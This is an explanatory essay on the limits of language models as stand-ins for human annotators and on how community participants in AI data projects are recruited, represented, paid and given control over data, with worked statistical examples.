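*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. Nearly every model gave less varied answers than real members of the group, whatever the identity or measure. The researchers call this flattening. When they sorted the answers into five categories, 100 responses from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 tended to cover only three.

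The models could also sound more like outsiders imitating a group than like its members. When asked to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border. This problem appeared in questions about people's lives and political opinions but not in labelling tasks such as judging toxicity, while flattening appeared in both. Making the models' output more random didn't solve the flattening, because GPT-4 began to produce nonsense before its answers became as varied as people's.

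All four models date from 2023 and are long out of date. Wang and colleagues expected the problem to last, because training rewards a model for producing the most likely text. Newer work by Amin and colleagues, who compared models before and after the later stages of training that turn them into assistants, gives this some support. Those stages made the models' estimates about ten times less variable. Consistency helps a model estimate an average, but it is a serious fault in a model meant to represent the range of people in a group.

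Standard checks may lead a developer to approve a model because it ignores the minority of annotators. *AltRA-Test (2026)* simulated a test for deciding whether a model can replace human annotators, using a pool with a larger and a smaller group. A model that followed the larger group usually passed, even if it was somewhat less consistent than the human annotators. When the larger group dominated the pool, a model that faithfully followed the smaller group rarely passed, even if it was more consistent.

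### Work that still needs people

A model is most useful for estimating the average view of a large group, testing a labelling task before hiring anyone, or sparing people some of the most distressing material. It is a poor substitute for people when the group is small, when the developer needs to know how its members disagree, or when the language is changing. Tattle's list of slurs needs regular updates because people keep inventing insults and coded terms, which a model may not have encountered.

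People also have to decide what the labels should be and whether the project should go ahead. A model can predict that a community would object to a category, but its prediction can't replace the community's consent. Amin and colleagues themselves say that direct participation may matter more than statistical accuracy when the stakes are high.

The savings may be small, because somebody has to check the model's ratings against those of real members of each group. Fifty ratings for each of 120 comments, as in their study, would cost about $900 at the *ModelCitizens* rate, whereas Suvarna and colleagues spent only about $375 per group on ingroup ratings for the entire dataset. A smaller check might be enough for some purposes, and a model would save money on a much larger collection. But the most expensive groups to recruit are often small ones, for which a model's estimates are least reliable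 and the check matters most.

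## Whom the participants represent and who decides

A project that pays community members, instead of asking a language model to imitate them, still has to show that they judge as the rest of the community would. This is a statistical question that researchers can answer with a better sample. Even a perfect sample would not settle the political questions of whether the participants may speak for the community and whether anyone has to act on what they say.

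### How people come to take part

Most projects take people's word that they belong to a group. This is probably the best rule for sexuality or religion, where researchers would otherwise have to guess. But self-identification includes only people willing to tell a stranger that they belong to the group.

Let $c$ be the share of a group that a project can reach. If a proportion $p_r$ of the reachable members find a post toxic, and a proportion $p_m$ of those it misses, then the project's estimate differs from the true proportion $p$ by

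$$p_r - p = (1-c)(p_r - p_m)$$

Suppose 30% of a group would disclose their identity to a researcher, and 50% of them find a post toxic, compared with 70% of those who wouldn't disclose. The true figure for the group is 64%, but a project that recruits only from the 30% will find about 50%. Hiring ten times as many raters from the same 30% won't close the gap, and the project can't calculate the gap because it doesn't know $p_m$, the rate among those who wouldn't disclose.

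Online panels make it easy to fill quotas. *Whose View of Safety?* used one, Prolific, to recruit similar numbers of raters by age, gender and ethnicity. A panel still leaves out people who are offline, who don't read the language of the task or who never signed up. It can also have too few people from smaller groups. The study recruited only men and women because the researchers doubted they could find enough people of other genders in every combination of age and ethnicity.

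Open calls attract people who care about the subject. *That is Unacceptable* (2025), a study of how people judge attempts to "cancel" celebrities, sought interested participants instead of crowdworkers. It recruited 30 students, 17 activists and 10 researchers, and the pool was unbalanced on several demographic characteristics. Interested people may work more carefully, but they probably also hold stronger opinions than those who don't take part.

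Organisations are often the quickest way to reach a small group, and the way its members trust most. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, a study of reclaimed slurs, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) recruited annotators through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML. Fifty-four people filled in the screening form and 21 finished the task. Members of such networks know a lot about AI, unlike most people whose posts a filter removes. Sheppard and colleagues add that Queer in AI consists mainly of English speakers from richer countries. Chance and colleagues say they weren't trying to represent the three communities.

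All these routes favour educated people who are comfortable with technology, as Bondre points out in an essay for the Technical University of Munich's AI ethics institute. *Community-engaged artificial intelligence research* (Loftus, Balch and colleagues, 2024) describes an alternative used in a study of organ donation in Singapore, where researchers chose postal codes at random and knocked on doors in the evenings and at weekends. This works well for the general public, but to reach a group that makes up 1% of households, researchers would have to knock on about 100 doors for each participant, and some participants might not want to discuss their identity on the doorstep.

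### How much identity explains

Recruiting participants by identity makes sense only if identity is related to how people judge. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this relationship in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, using three datasets in which many people had rated the same items. No single demographic characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the disagreement about an item, and in a dataset of chatbot conversations none explained more than 1.7%. Two people from the same group agreed only slightly more often than two people from different groups. The largest difference was 3.1 percentage points, with overall agreement between 63% and 71%.

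These numbers seem to show that identity barely matters, but a small share of the variation can go with a large difference between groups. Take two groups of equal size whose members find a post offensive at rates that differ by $d$, with an average rate of $\bar p$. Group membership then explains

$$\frac{(d/2)^2}{\bar p(1-\bar p)}$$

of the variation in their labels. If 62.5% of one group and 37.5% of the other object to the post, $d$ is 0.25 and the formula gives 6.25%. A majority vote in one group would remove the post and a majority vote in the other would keep it, yet nearly 94% of the variation lies within the groups. Two members of the same group would agree about the post 53% of the time, and members of different groups 47%. Real datasets often have more than two groups, so this only gives a sense of scale.

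Wang and colleagues explain the pattern by splitting a person's label into three parts:

$$y = \text{average for the item} + \text{shift for the group} + \text{personal remainder}$$

A rater's personal deviation from their group's average is usually much larger than the group's deviation from the overall average. Averaging over $n$ raters from the same group divides the variance of the personal deviations by $n$ but leaves the group's deviation unchanged. When the researchers told language models about the raters' demographics, predictions of individual labels hardly improved, but the squared error for group averages fell by about a tenth. Some of that gain came from better estimates of what people in general would say, rather than better estimates of how groups differ.

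Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained a small Llama model to predict individuals' ratings. They used 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people on five tasks, from politeness to the safety of chatbots. The model predicted ratings much better when given the annotator's identity than when given their age, gender, race and education. For annotators who were not in the training data, adding those four attributes made almost no difference.

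*Who and What?* suggests that some demographic effects in earlier work reflected the habits of a few individuals. If three harsh raters in their sixties each label 50 posts, an analysis that treats the 150 labels as independent may conclude that older people are harsher. The study accounted for each rater's general severity, and no rater characteristic had a clear effect by itself in two of its four datasets, including one on offensiveness in which earlier researchers had found such effects. The method shrinks weak effects towards zero, so it may have missed some real ones.

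The study also tested whether one panel could replace another by randomly splitting 4,309 annotators into two halves with similar demographics. Only about half of the effects in the data appeared in both halves. A developer who replaces a panel with another that has a similar mix of ages, genders and nationalities therefore can't assume that the labels will show the same patterns.

*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) reports mostly small associations between demographics and labels for election posts. The strongest, 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, was between political ideology and calling a post speculation. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributes 92% of the variation in labels for sexism to the tweets, which leaves 8% for demographics and everything else. But the 92% includes the difference between a sexist tweet and a harmless one,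 so it doesn't measure how much of the disagreement about a single tweet comes from the labellers' identities.

The study of reclaimed slurs shows how much members of a group can disagree. For each of three slurs, Chance and colleagues had members of the group it targets label 100 posts. Annotators said whether they would want a moderation system to report each post if its author belonged to their group. Agreement was not far above chance, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.17 and 0.20 for all three slurs. One post joked about women wanting "a lemonade moment". One annotator took this as a reference to Beyoncé, and another thought it was nonsense.

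The posts came without the author's profile or the surrounding conversation, which probably accounts for some of the disagreement. No outsiders labelled the posts, so the study can't show whether members agree more or less than outsiders would. But the disagreement is a good reason to distrust a gold label that rests on two or three members of a group.

Groups can differ on average even though identity only weakly predicts a person's answer. A developer who adds one Black annotator to a panel gets that person's opinion. To learn what Black users tend to think, the developer needs enough Black annotators for their personal differences to average out.

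### Why intersections run out of people

A Black woman may see a post differently from both white women and Black men, and pooling her answers with either group would hide this. But each extra characteristic divides the panel again. If the characteristics are unrelated, a panel of $N$ people contains on average

$$N \times s_1 \times s_2 \times \dots \times s_k$$

people with a particular combination, where each $s$ is the share with one of the characteristics. Suppose half of a 1,000-person panel are women, a quarter are under 30, 12% are Black and 7% are LGBTQ+. The expected number of young Black LGBTQ+ women is

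$$1{,}000 \times 0.5 \times 0.25 \times 0.12 \times 0.07 \approx 1$$

Real datasets have the same problem. The collection that Gordon and colleagues used for jury learning had 17,280 raters, a very large number for this kind of research. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* counts 2,535 combinations of characteristics in it. An even spread would put about seven raters in each combination, but raters are never spread evenly.

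*Whose View of Safety?* addressed the problem by recruiting 23 to 25 people for each of 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. Paying them $22.50 each cost about $16,000. Each person rated only about 50 of the 1,000 images, so a typical image got one rating from each combination. That is enough to compare young Black women with other raters across the whole collection, but not to determine what young Black women think of a particular image. Adding a third gender would have raised the number of combinations to 45, and adding three levels of education as well would have raised it to 135. With the same pay and number of people per combination, that would have required more than 3,200 people and about $73,000.

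The researchers divided the level of agreement within each group by its agreement with everyone else, so a score above 1 means that members agree with each other more than with outsiders. Black raters as a whole scored 1.12, which partly hid the higher scores of Black raters from Generation Z (1.39) and Black Millennials (1.30). These were the only two of the 31 pairs of characteristics whose scores remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. Combining characteristics therefore matters for some groups, but a researcher who tests dozens of combinations without such a correction will also find a few significant scores by chance.

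Small cells also threaten privacy. Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographic profiles helped their model mainly when an annotator's combination of traits was unique, because the profile then identified that annotator. Anyone who knows the person could also use the profile to identify them.

Some people are also excluded or hidden because they don't fit the demographic categories. *Who and What?* left out annotators who preferred not to answer a demographic question and those with more than one recorded sexuality or religion. Alderman and colleagues describe the same problem in health data, where small groups are grouped under "other" and researchers sometimes remove patients who are neither male nor female.

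### When a poor sample is better than none

Giving up on community panels would not solve these problems, because the usual alternative is to rely on whichever crowdworkers are available, and they are a poor sample of the affected group too. Community involvement is also rare. Loftus and colleagues estimated that only 21 of about 10,880 papers on AI in health care, or 0.2%, described any, and only one of them involved community members in designing the system. The true share is probably higher, since their search covered only papers that used words such as "community" or "rural". However, they used a very generous definition of community involvement, which included data from anywhere outside academic hospitals.

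Some contributions don't depend on a representative sample. The volunteer from Singapore who spotted a copyright problem in the Wikibench trial didn't need to be typical of Singaporeans to be right about it. Representativeness matters when a project uses its participants to estimate what a group thinks.

For estimates, Amin and colleagues provide a formula that makes the trade-off explicit. If $k$ raters estimate the share of a group that finds a post toxic, the expected squared error of their average is

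$$\mu^2 + \gamma V + \frac{(1-\gamma)V}{k}$$

where $\mu$ is their bias, $V$ is the variance of one rater's answer and $\gamma$ is the correlation between the raters' errors. More raters reduce only the last term. The first two remain however many people a project hires, and $\gamma$ may be high if they all come from one circle of friends.

Suppose 60% of a group finds a post toxic. Among members of an activist organisation the figure is 75%, and among outsiders it is 40%. If everyone's errors are independent, the comparison looks like this:

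| Raters | Squared bias | Random error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 activists | 0.0225 | 0.0375 | 0.060 |
| 20 activists | 0.0225 | 0.0094 | 0.032 |
| 100 outsiders | 0.0400 | 0.0024 | 0.042 |

Five activists give a worse estimate than 100 outsiders, but 20 give a better one. If 85% of the activists found the post toxic, their estimate would be worse than the outsiders' no matter how many activists took part.

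In practice nobody knows the 60% figure, so a project would have to estimate it. It could choose about a hundred posts, recruit a larger sample of the group by other routes, and check whether the participants or the outsiders came closer to that sample's answers. It could test a language model's estimates the same way. The larger sample must not share the participants' blind spots, so a second panel from Prolific would be a weak check on a first one. Amin and colleagues compared models and crowdworkers with a large sample of this kind, but they didn't test activists or people who had taken part in workshops.

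### A sample is not a mandate

A random sample of 1,000 benefit recipients could show quite precisely what recipients think of a fraud model, but none of the 1,000 would have the authority to accept the model on behalf of other recipients. The head of a claimants' union could have that authority for her members even if her opinions were unusual, because they elected her to negotiate for them and can vote her out.

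Developers blur this distinction when they choose the spokespeople themselves. Birhane and colleagues cite an extreme precedent from the 1920s, when British colonial governments ruled through local chiefs and customs and used this appearance of participation to claim legitimacy. A workshop on hate speech is far less extreme, but it raises the same question of whom the chosen representatives answer to.

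Birhane and colleagues also argue that participation organised by a company can't replace democratic politics. Citizens have a right to hold decision-makers to account that invited participants lack, and this matters most where the state can use force. Invitations also tend to miss the worst-off, including people who can't read well, have no spare time or lack social connections.

A mandate doesn't guarantee influence. Amsterdam's Participation Council advised against the city's fraud model, but the city carried on with it. A mandate also can't make a divided community agree. If the annotators in the study of reclaimed slurs elected a committee to set the rules for a filter, many would be subject to rules they had opposed. A mandate is easier to accept when it is narrow, such as one covering the categories in one dataset for one year, and when the committee publishes the minority's objections.

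### Participation as work or as consultation

In *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022) argue that machine learning already depends on a great deal of participation, much of it unpaid. People who post photographs online supply image collections such as ImageNet, and people label pictures when they solve reCAPTCHA puzzles to log in to a website. Google once sent contractors into the streets to photograph the faces of people from minority groups, who got a small reward for signing a consent form. This addressed a shortage of examples, but the people photographed had no say in how Google used the pictures.

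Sloane and colleagues call this participation as work, and distinguish it from participation as consultation and as justice. In consultation, developers ask for people's views in a short project but make the decisions themselves. They warn that consultation can become a performance, as when a city requires builders to hold a public workshop before granting a permit. Participation as justice means a long partnership in which people can challenge harm and shape the outcome. "Participation-washing" means using the language of participation to describe an arrangement that doesn't change who holds power.

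The paper proposes fairly modest remedies. Companies should ask for consent, offer an alternative to people who refuse, and pay those who agree. Consultations should suit the setting and reach the right people, and partnerships should last. The paper also recommends a public database of participation projects that failed.

Birhane and colleagues disagree with the wider definition of participation because they hold that a person can't participate without knowing it. The wider definition is useful for working out whom a company ought to pay. But if solving a reCAPTCHA counts as participation, a person can participate without having any influence, so the narrower definition is better for identifying who has it.

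Paid work and consultation are acceptable in themselves, but the complaint is justified when a project calls them community control. The raters in *ModelCitizens* knew what they would be paid for half an hour of work, and nobody told them that the work gave them control over a filter.

Well-meant projects can also limit what participants get to question. Birhane and colleagues discuss the Data Card Playbook, a set of group activities for documenting datasets. Participants get fixed roles and clear tasks, which probably improves the documentation. But the activities leave little room to ask whether anyone should build the system, and good documentation could also improve a program that helps a government target refugees.

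Lupetti, Zaga and Cila (2026), in *Participatory AI Justice in HCI*, write that most participatory AI projects end up performative, with participants commenting on particular settings while others make the main design decisions. They base this widely shared judgement on earlier critiques rather than a count of projects. The law does little to change this in Europe, because the EU's AI Act contains few requirements for participation, according to Bondre.

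### Who controls the data afterwards

Some communities have tried to keep control of their data instead of relying on a developer's goodwill. The best-known case in Birhane and colleagues' paper is the Māori in New Zealand. Over ten days in 2018, speakers of te reo Māori recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech, enough to build tools such as speech recognition. They then refused to share the recordings with companies and set up data sovereignty protocols, under which any project that uses the data must directly benefit Māori people, and Māori must carry it out. They argued that outsiders with no connection to the language would otherwise shape its future.

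Participants in the translation project run by Masakhane, the African language network, voted on meeting agendas and could move freely between roles. This gave them a lot of control over the research but little over how the resulting data and tools were used. Birhane and colleagues warn that companies could use these to improve their own products without giving anything back.

The Esethu Framework, which African language researchers introduced in 2025 together with a collection of isiXhosa speech, includes a licence meant to return some of a dataset's benefits to the community that produced it. How much speakers gain depends on whether anyone pays and whether the community can enforce the terms. To enforce them, a community first has to discover that a company trained a model on its recordings, and then find the money for a lawyer.

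Contributors don't always want this kind of control. Tattle, for example, had to decide whether social media companies could use its list of slurs. It considered whether to charge them, and whether contributors should share the income or be able to withdraw their work. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues interviewed 12 contributors and staff, and found that most contributors thought such decisions were outside their expertise and left them to Tattle. Those who gave an opinion leaned towards giving the platforms the data for free if it would protect even a few more people. One said this was unfair, but that refusing to deal with the platforms was "not an option". Only one contributor pressed for more independence from the industry.

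Many contributors had more urgent problems than data licences, and nobody could offer them a realistic way to make the platforms pay, so we can't conclude that they were happy without control. But the interviews show that a right to vote won't produce collective government if people lack the time or interest to use it. Tattle had still not settled on a system when the study came out in 2026.

If 60% of speakers vote to publish their recordings, the other 40% could find their voices online against their will. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that a project decide early which choices need group agreement and which it leaves to individuals. For recordings, the group could vote on whether to publish at all, and each speaker could then decide whether to be included. A project can also share recordings with a limited group instead of releasing them openly. Databrary, a library of videos of children's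 behaviour, admits only researchers who have had ethics training and whose institution has an ethics board.

The evidence on these arrangements consists of case descriptions. The Māori achieved their main aim, which was to keep companies from obtaining their recordings. But none of the accounts compares a community-controlled dataset with a similar one under ordinary terms, so the effect on the quality of the technology or on people's incomes is unknown. As Birhane and colleagues point out, many benefits of participation, such as confidence and shared knowledge, are gradual and hard to measure, but a project could at least count the requests it refused, the money it received and the people who withdrew their data.

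### What to report about participants

Readers can judge a sample of annotators only if researchers describe it. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) notes that researchers often publish a single combined label for each item or leave out the annotators' characteristics.

Alderman and colleagues published STANDING Together, a set of 29 recommendations for health datasets. A total of 194 people from 25 countries voted on drafts, 26 people settled the final version at a two-day meeting, and a committee of 12 patients and members of the public advised throughout. One part recommends that the people who compile a dataset describe its composition and limitations, and the other recommends that those who use it look for biases that could harm particular groups. The recommendations are based on the view that every dataset has limitations, so a dataset whose makers mention none is more suspect than one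 with a long list. The project relied partly on public calls and unpaid volunteers, which shows how hard it is to avoid the usual ways of recruiting participants.

The recommendations are mainly about the patients in the data. Applied to people who label data or review a model, the same principle suggests that a study should report:

- how it defined the group, and who decided whether a person belonged
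- where and in which languages it recruited, and how many people it invited, lost and kept
- the participants' backgrounds, including how many chose "other" or declined to answer, and whom the study failed to reach
- how many people from each group labelled each item, and how far they disagreed
- the hours and the pay
- what the participants could decide, whether anyone had chosen them as representatives, and what the developer did with their advice
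- who controls the data now, and whether participants can withdraw

Chance and colleagues say in one place that six people annotated the posts containing the anti-gay slur, and in another that nine did. With so few annotators, the difference affects how far readers can rely on the results.

Full reporting on annotators conflicts with privacy when a panel is small. *GENDIS* (2026), a study of YouTube comments about gender, had nine annotators, three each from India, Kenya and Nigeria, who labelled comments from their own countries. The paper reports their rates of pay and the 10 to 12 hours each spent on the work, but it describes their backgrounds by country team because individual profiles could have revealed who they were. According to the paper, the panels are also too small to link disagreement to any particular annotator characteristic.
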